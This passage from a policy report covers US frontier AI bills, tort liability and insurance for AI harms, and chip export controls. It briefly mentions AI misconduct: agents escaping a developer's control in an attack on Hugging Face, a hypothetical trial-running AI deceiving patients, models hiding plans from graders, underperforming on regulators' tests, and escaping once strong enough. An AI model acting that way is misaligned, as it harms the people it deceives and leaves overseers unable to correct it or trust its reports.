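Under the bill, Anthropic could have seen the evidence behind the June order and might have trained its new classifier before losing either model. But it could still have lost them for 45 days without a judge reviewing the case, because courts could hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order.

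The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than the word's ordinary meaning. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. A court might well require more, since otherwise "imminent" would mean very little.

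The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to use the new procedure or cite another reason. But officials could usually find another reason. They could, for instance, send the same export control letter as before and say that foreign spies might learn from the model.

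An order to stop a model works only if the developer is able to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain that ability (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### The price of the July bill

The July text would bar states from imposing their own disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers in connection with catastrophic risk. That would displace most of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The ban has no end date, unlike the three-year ban in the June draft. States could still enforce general laws, so California could continue its unfair competition and nuisance suit against OpenAI.

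The ban appears to take effect when the bill becomes law, while the federal duty to have a framework starts a year later. During that year, California could not enforce its framework rules, and no federal ones would be in effect. The ban would also protect developers of every size, including those whose models fall below the federal compute threshold. If a small model were very good at designing pathogens, no state could make its developer publish the test results. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods will let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation.

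If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules on free speech grounds, the ban on state rules might survive, because the bill does not make the ban depend on those rules. The July text also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they don't fall within the three areas.

Trahan has since proposed a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, which removes the most serious objection to the July bill. But the revision sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so companies would still have much of the power to decide what is safe.

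### Approval first, or evaluators inside

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package" (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

The difference between FRONTIER and a licensing law matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Under FRONTIER, a developer may release the model, and the government can stop it only with evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer needs approval first, uncertainty delays the release, so the developer has a strong reason to help resolve it. However, officials may delay good models out of excessive caution or the kind of favouritism that critics suspected in June. A licensing law also needs some control over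 internal use, because approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

Senator Schiff's September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies and argued that Congress had to make them compulsory. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring this. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a draft text soon afterwards. Transformer reports that the draft would put government evaluators inside the companies. The table compares the SAFE AI Act with the July version of FRONTIER, the most detailed of the bills.

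| | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards? | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks; companies write the rest | The federal government |
| Who tests? | The developer and its hired auditor; for the largest companies, a licensed verification organisation too | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model, and on what showing? | The Secretary of Commerce, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The government, if the model poses "a serious and immediate danger" |
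| What about internal use? | Incident reports, verification and emergency orders all cover it | Evaluators work on site; the government may limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Who pays for harm? | No new rule for developers; licensed verifiers are almost immune from lawsuits | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties |
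| State laws | Overrides them on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| Start | Most duties after a year | Most measures after 18 months |

Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted to leave room for her state's own safeguards, although Republicans have led most of the attempts to override state AI laws.

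### A speed limit for AI

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Other bills address the safety of particular models. The limits are meant for recursive self-improvement, when each new model could arrive before anyone has understood the last one.

Suppose a regulator measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete and lets that length double at most every six months (the rates here are invented). A company whose models can handle eight-hour tasks today could reach 32-hour tasks in a year. If automated research made the length double every two months instead, a company without the limit would have models that handle 512-hour tasks by then. The limit would give evaluators time to find out what a 32-hour model does before they faced a more capable one.

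Such a rule would be very hard to enforce. A developer often doesn't know how capable a model is until it has trained it, so it could break the limit by accident. The regulator would then have to decide whether the company may keep the model, study it or use it to build others. A company could also train a model to do badly on the regulator's measure. Amodei has proposed a fixed wait before a company uses a new model in research. This would be much easier to check, but a company could still make a very large jump in capability at the end of each wait.

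Regulators would also need good measurements to set a sensible limit. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. The two bills could work well together, since regulators could use CAISI's measurements to set a later limit.

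The SAFE AI draft would also require human oversight of AI research, but its effect would depend on what counts as oversight. A person who approved 400 AI-proposed experiments in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. A useful rule would therefore limit how many experiments one person may approve, or require closer review of those that could most increase a model's abilities.

Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, so the speed limit could come into force after the acceleration it is supposed to prevent. Some delay may be justified, because the government must hire evaluators and write rules, and hasty rules are often bad. But a duty to report incidents needs little preparation,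 so Congress could start it immediately.

### The draft Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

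These thresholds are close to FRONTIER's, but much of the rest is weaker. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and they would need no licence and have no standards to meet. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Since the draft would also displace the state laws, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

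To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. American courts usually give some weight to an agency's technical judgement, and under FRONTIER they could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A judge with no training in AI might have to choose between rival experts within days, while the model remained in use.

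FRONTIER lets the government stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, and the better order depends on how often the government is right. Let *q* be the chance that the model really is dangerous, *H* the expected harm from each day of leaving a dangerous model in use, and *C* the daily cost of suspending a safe one. It is better to stop first if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a suspension costs the company and its customers $50 million a day, while a dangerous model has a 1% daily chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a day. Stopping first is then better if the government is right more than a third of the time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom the draft made "viscerally angry", points out that it requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it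 in use. The judge must therefore weigh *C* but may overlook *H*, although a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would presumably not ignore it.

The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim is scathing about the draft but thinks it improves on FRONTIER in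 a few areas, including company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. After its treatment by the Pentagon and the Commerce Department earlier in the year, the company would understandably want a judge to decide. But it could have asked for a judge to review every suspension within two weeks, which would protect it from a vindictive official without leaving a dangerous model running in the meantime. Anthropic's commercial interest also better explains why the evaluators should certify themselves than fear of officials does.

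### "Not AI companies"

A month before the leak, twenty organisations had asked Senate leaders for nearly the opposite. Their letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), urged Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. It also called for compulsory independent evaluations, both before companies use models internally and before they release them, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as individuals such as Daniel Kokotajlo and the New York legislator Alex Bores.

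Anthropic's draft meets neither the letter's demand for government standards nor its demand on state laws. The July FRONTIER bill partly meets the demand for standards but fails on state laws, and Trahan's revision does roughly the reverse. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to satisfying the letter, apart from its slow start. A week after the letter, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that goes further than any of these texts and would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)).

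### The case against the bills

Libertarian critics object mainly to a patchwork of different state rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws with a single standard. All three current proposals fail this test. Londono has a point, since reporting the same incident to several governments on different deadlines adds paperwork without improving safety. For now, though, the burden is modest, because a company can usually satisfy all the state laws by following the strictest. State laws also protect the public if Congress writes a bad law or a later administration stops enforcing a good one.

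A developer might worry more about its trade secrets. The verifiers would see unreleased models and security plans, and a copy of their findings could end up in a government office that foreign spies would target. FRONTIER deals with this fairly well. It lets companies require auditors to read sensitive documents on site and forbid them to take copies, and it exempts the verifiers' reports from public records requests. The remaining risk of a leak seems smaller than the risk of letting companies keep all the evidence of danger to themselves.

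The strongest practical objection is that the government may not be able to do the work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that a testing requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The July FRONTIER text creates an Under Secretary but appropriates no money for the job, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. A separate bill from Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

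The regulator's staff need not be large. If five companies each released a model every two months, the regulator would have 30 models to review each year. A team that took four weeks over each could review 13 a year, so three teams would be enough. With ten people in each team (an invented figure, like the others), the regulator would need 30 specialists, fewer than the EU's AI Office already has in its safety unit. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because they could earn far more at the companies they regulate.

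Supporters of private verifiers reply that good tests don't exist yet, so the government couldn't simply hire people to run them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that licensing would turn a few small non-profits into a real industry and attract investment to the science of measuring AI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. A sensible law might use both, with private organisations developing new tests and government evaluators repeating a sample of them.

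### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December. The July FRONTIER Act was a formal House bill, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, 2026), while Trahan's revision was a newer proposal. Schiff had just introduced the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft open for comment. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. This matters little for the proposals that were only weeks old, since their sponsors probably wrote them with the new Congress in mind.

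Some kind of federal law looks more likely than it did a year earlier. OpenAI emailed congressional offices in September to urge them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to the IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*. But the companies and the White House want Congress to override state laws, and the newest proposals wouldn't do that. The 99 to 1 vote suggests that Congress won't override them without getting something in return, so the most likely bargain is preemption in exchange for federal standards. In its letter, the coalition warned against accepting weak standards in such a trade. If Congress makes one, it could at least leave each state law in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect, which would burden the companies very little.

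## Making developers pay for harm

An injured person can already sue an AI developer under tort law, the mostly court-made law of compensation for injuries, without Congress passing anything new. No company can cancel tort law, and it doesn't depend on a regulator spotting the danger first. Its main weakness is that courts normally act only after the harm.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

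Most injury claims allege negligence. The victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the accident it would prevent and *L* the loss. If a $1 million test would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident (invented figures), the expected loss is $5 million, more than the test costs, so skipping the test is negligent.

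Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?* with the example of blasting. A person hit by rubble from a nearby blast can claim compensation however careful the blaster was, because the law treats blasting as "abnormally dangerous". Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category. A separate kind of strict liability covers defective products, and many current lawsuits against AI companies rely on it.

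Courts normally award compensatory damages, which match the victim's loss. They can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, usually malice or recklessness.

Like a fine, compensation can't exceed what the company is worth. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls harms beyond that limit "practically non-compensable" and says he believes they make up most of the expected harm from AI. If so, a developer that faces only ordinary damages will pay for its chatbot's smaller mistakes and ignore most of the risk it creates.

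### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" this missing liability, so that a developer pays for it when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Their losses are modest, but the accident shows that the developer released a system that deceives people to reach its goals, and a similar fault could have caused far greater harm.

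Under Weil's proposal, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The court compensates the patients without making them prove negligence.
2. The jury estimates the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected from its conduct. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, this means the estimate of a reasonable person who knew what the developer knew or should have known at the time.
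3. The court adds punitive damages to cover that harm, and increases them to allow for the chance that the same conduct would have caused no accident and no lawsuit.

In its simplest form, the calculation for the last step is

*D* = (*p* × *H*) / *a*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *a* the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful claim, and *D* the extra damages.

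Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the conduct also has a 10% chance of causing a compensable accident, the extra damages for that accident have to be $10 billion. A 10% chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average, the same as the expected loss to everyone else. If it could remove the risk for $200 million, it would save money by doing so, and it would have this incentive before anyone was hurt.

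The attack on Hugging Face resembles the hypothetical clinical trial. Hugging Face's own losses may have been fairly small. Under Weil's rule, if it sued OpenAI, the jury would also have to consider what else might have happened when a developer lost control of its agents.

### Can a court do this?

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, faults current law for requiring provable negligence and limiting punitive damages too tightly. Weil's proposal would therefore need help from judges or legislators.

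Estimating the risk would be hard. Weil concedes that there may be no single correct figure, but thinks a jury could choose a reasonable one with the help of expert witnesses. But those experts might disagree widely. If the patients' expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the developer's expert put it at 1 in 100,000, the extra damages would be $10 billion under the first estimate and $100 million under the second.

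The jury might not hear such experts at all. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oakland barred an AI expert from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" in a civil trial that April. The trial was about OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business, so the size of the risk mattered much less than it would in one of Weil's cases. Still, the ruling suggests that a judge may be wary of letting a jury hear such testimony.

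The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. If the patients' losses were $50 million, that would allow about $450 million in punitive damages. The developer's average cost would be $45 million, or 4.5% of the $1 billion it should bear. But the limit isn't absolute. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) also argues for reforming these rules.

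The most serious problem is that a smaller accident may never happen. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 0.1%, the extra damages in the example rise to $1 trillion, which no company can pay. If an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to escape control, courts would have no earlier accident to award damages for. Safety researchers worry about this case more than most others.

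Liability could even reduce the number of warnings before a catastrophe. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might work hard to eliminate small accidents while doing little about the catastrophic risk. He proposes basing the damages mainly on accidents that a company can't prevent without also reducing the larger risk. A developer might stop a chatbot from insulting customers with a simple filter, so an insult should add little to the damages. Stopping an agent from deceiving its overseers probably requires real progress on safety, so a harmful deception should add a lot. Someone would have to sort accidents into these two groups, and safety researchers are the obvious people to do it.

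Suing before the disaster is unlikely to work either. American courts generally require a plaintiff to show a specific injury that has happened or is about to happen, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that a claim over existential risk would succeed.

### How a finding becomes evidence of fault

Safety research can affect a trial without any change in the law, because it helps define reasonable care. A published finding can show that a developer should have known about a danger and that a remedy existed.

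Suppose a developer's graders see a model's written reasoning during training, and the model later attacks a company without revealing its plan in that reasoning. The victim's lawyer could show the jury OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the position paper that researchers from several developers signed, and Redwood Research's low estimate of the work needed to catch most such errors. Under Hand's formula, skipping that work would look negligent. The victim would still have to prove that the graders' access caused the model to hide its plan, which even specialists would struggle to do.

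A safety finding carries more weight in court once a developer has acted on it. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice mostly compare a defendant's behaviour with its industry's best practices. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If a rival released a similar model without such safeguards and someone used it to make a weapon, the victims could argue that the danger was well known and that other companies were already guarding against it.

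Companies can't fully protect themselves from liability by all ignoring the same finding. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Most juries, though, will find it easier to blame a company that did less than its competitors.

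Liability may also lead companies to discourage employees from putting warnings in writing, or to send those warnings through lawyers, whose advice is usually confidential. A written warning is excellent evidence of negligence and, if the company ignored it, perhaps of recklessness. Strict liability weakens the incentive to avoid such warnings, because ignorance is no defence to it. Weil's rule also counts what the developer should have known, so a company would gain less by avoiding knowledge of the risks.

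### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

The best-known lawsuit against a frontier developer began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model Adam used. OpenAI denies causing his death.

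In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve similar cases under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' motion concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December there were 33 cases.

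The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service rather than a product, and strict product liability would not apply to a service. The families suing OpenAI reply that they object to how the company designed ChatGPT, for example to encourage emotional intimacy.

A federal court in Florida accepted a similar argument in *Garcia*, an earlier case that a mother brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind the judge in San Francisco. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

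Other courts are hearing cases about violence against third parties. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that a parallel case in state court should end this one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge disagreed but did not decide who was at fault.

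A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University could matter more for catastrophic misuse. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer would probably make a similar argument if a terrorist used its model to make a pathogen, but the argument might be harder to make because developers test their models for that danger and publish the results.

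State governments have also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October, four months after a similar one from Florida. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe, especially for children. They also cite the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In that count, Iowa is asking a court to judge how a developer runs its experiments, as California did in its November suit.

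KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to pay damages in any of these cases. The cases do show that such claims can get past the first legal obstacles, and the pretrial exchange of evidence may reveal how companies decide to release their models. But each death has one victim and a record of the conversations to show a jury, and the victims of an engineered pandemic would have no such record. The families are also asking for compensation that OpenAI can easily afford. None of the cases tests whether a court would make a developer pay for a disaster that did not happen.

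### When insurers make companies safer

Weil also wants compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising as models become more dangerous, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance makes victims more likely to be compensated. It may also lead insurers to act as private inspectors, looking for problems before an accident happens.

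Insurance can give a company less reason to be careful, because someone else bears its losses. Trout examines when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this problem. They seem to do so mainly for rare, very large accidents. Studies of environmental insurance suggest that cover for small, frequent pollution does little good or even makes companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks reduces harm. Insurers also give a single enormous policy much more attention than many small ones.

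The nuclear industry offers the closest model. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear businesses, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to the results. It began under government pressure because no insurer wanted to cover the first plants.

Existing insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. Trout expects an ordinary insurance requirement to change little, and compares it with a stricter one.

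| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure? | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Against what? | Many harms, mostly small; insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophic risks, which insurers may not exclude |
| For how much? | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure? | Almost anyone, including a company's own insurance subsidiary | Only highly rated insurers that the developer doesn't own |
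| Likely result | Insurers wait to see what losses occur | One specialist insurer studies the risk in advance |

Insurers told Trout that they might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Probably nobody would sell cover above about $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that they own together, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers refuse. The developers in a mutual would have to pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others.

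Insurance works badly with negligence law. An insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer not to fund research into better safeguards, because these could raise the standard of reasonable care and make its customers liable more often. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for harm whether or not the customer took reasonable care, so it gains from anything that prevents accidents. This is a strong argument for combining insurance with strict liability.

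Insurance still can't cover the largest harms. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, which is 2% of the trillion-dollar loss in the earlier example. That amount would cover Weil's extra damages in that example only if the chance of a smaller accident were at least 5%. California and New York also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule before insurance could cover them.

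Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers can price the risk at all, pointing to their difficulties with cyberattacks. Trout replies that insurers can charge by crude measures, such as the size of a company's operations, and can refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections, as many now do when a customer doesn't use multi-factor authentication. A crude price would at least discourage companies from releasing models too widely too soon, but it would do little to reward the more careful of two developers of the same size. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

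Governments could start by requiring insurance in their own contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they buy only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks, and that regulators quickly decide whether insurers may exclude those risks.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on tort law. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil thinks it should be the main tool, because developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and liability corrects this directly. A developer that expects to pay for the harm has to find the best safeguard itself, so a regulator doesn't need to know which one to demand.

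Liability can deter a developer only if the developer sees the risk clearly. Trout lists overconfidence among the industry's main problems, and a chief executive who thinks a catastrophe is impossible will not spend much to avoid paying for one. Liability seems best suited to accidents that happen fairly often and reveal something about larger dangers. For a disaster that comes without warning, a government still needs the power to inspect a model or stop it.

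Liability could also make developers pay too much for ordinary accidents. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability could greatly raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. Customers would presumably bear that cost through higher prices. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because most victims would not be customers and the market gives them no protection.

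### Laws that would shield developers

Developers may also persuade legislators to limit these claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 already protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is doubtful whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

Newer proposals would limit the liability of AI developers specifically. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make with the developers' tools, provided the developer publishes certain information about the model and is not reckless. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers even from claims over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally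 or recklessly.

Such a shield would remove much of what makes tort law useful. The standard of reasonable care can become stricter whenever researchers find a better safeguard, without new legislation. If publishing a report is enough to avoid liability, a developer has no financial reason to adopt the safeguard, and victims who can prove only carelessness get nothing.

The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

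A limit on liability can be reasonable if the public gets enough in return. Since 1957, American law has capped what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident, but it requires operators to carry insurance and to share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Trout favours a similar bargain for AI, with strict but limited liability for catastrophes, and argues that a high cap would do little harm because companies can't do much more to prevent a $50 billion accident than a $20 billion one. But a low cap would undo Weil's remedy. If the law limited damages to $2 billion in the earlier example, the developer would pay only $200 million on average, a fifth of the loss it expected to cause.

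## Controlling the chips

Auditors, regulators and courts depend heavily on what a developer tells them and on the records it keeps. Computing power, or compute, is harder to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. Assuming a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, but a frontier developer still needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity.

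*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why compute is attractive to regulators. Outsiders can detect a large data centre, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and anyone with access can count them. None of this is true of an algorithm, which a researcher can memorise and take elsewhere. In addition, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors in 2023, and they rely on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government with influence over a few companies can therefore affect who trains frontier models almost anywhere.

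### The Megaspeed affair

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions apply when a company sells or ships a chip and include no technical means of tracking where it goes afterwards.

Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, was an Nvidia customer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 the government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, and in early December it unsealed an indictment. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a Chinese electronics executive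 of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the charges are unproven.

If the allegations are true, enforcement was slow. Officials had suspicions in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling until the following June, and public charges came about two years after the inquiry began. The problem is also wider than one company. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes purchases by institutions the controls were supposed to exclude. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study, calls it "indisputable" that smugglers divert AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries, although nobody knows how many chips they divert.

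### How location checks work

CSET thinks the best remedy is a system that regularly asks each chip to prove where it is, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results. The proof relies on timing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the landmark can be no more than

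*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. If a landmark in Singapore gets its answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds.

Because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow one might mean smuggling or just a congested network, so somebody has to investigate. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET calls the cost of a full system "feasible but non-trivial", presumably because inspections and record-keeping cost much more than a few servers.

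The checks can fail if a smuggler disconnects a chip. The regulator would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was or whether an honest customer had unplugged or broken it. If 1% of 100,000 chips stopped responding in a month (hypothetical figures), inspectors would have 1,000 cases to investigate. A skilled thief might also extract a chip's secret key and leave a small device in Singapore that uses the key to answer in the chip's place. The H100's built-in security was not designed to stop physical attacks, but opening thousands of chips one by one would be expensive.

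A location check also can't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Singapore over the internet, because the chips never move. Only controls on remote access, like those in the House's January bill, would cover such rentals.

CSET concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. That seems about right. The checks would have given officials a reason to visit a data centre with missing servers much earlier, which is worth having even if some smugglers evade them.

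### The Chip Security Act

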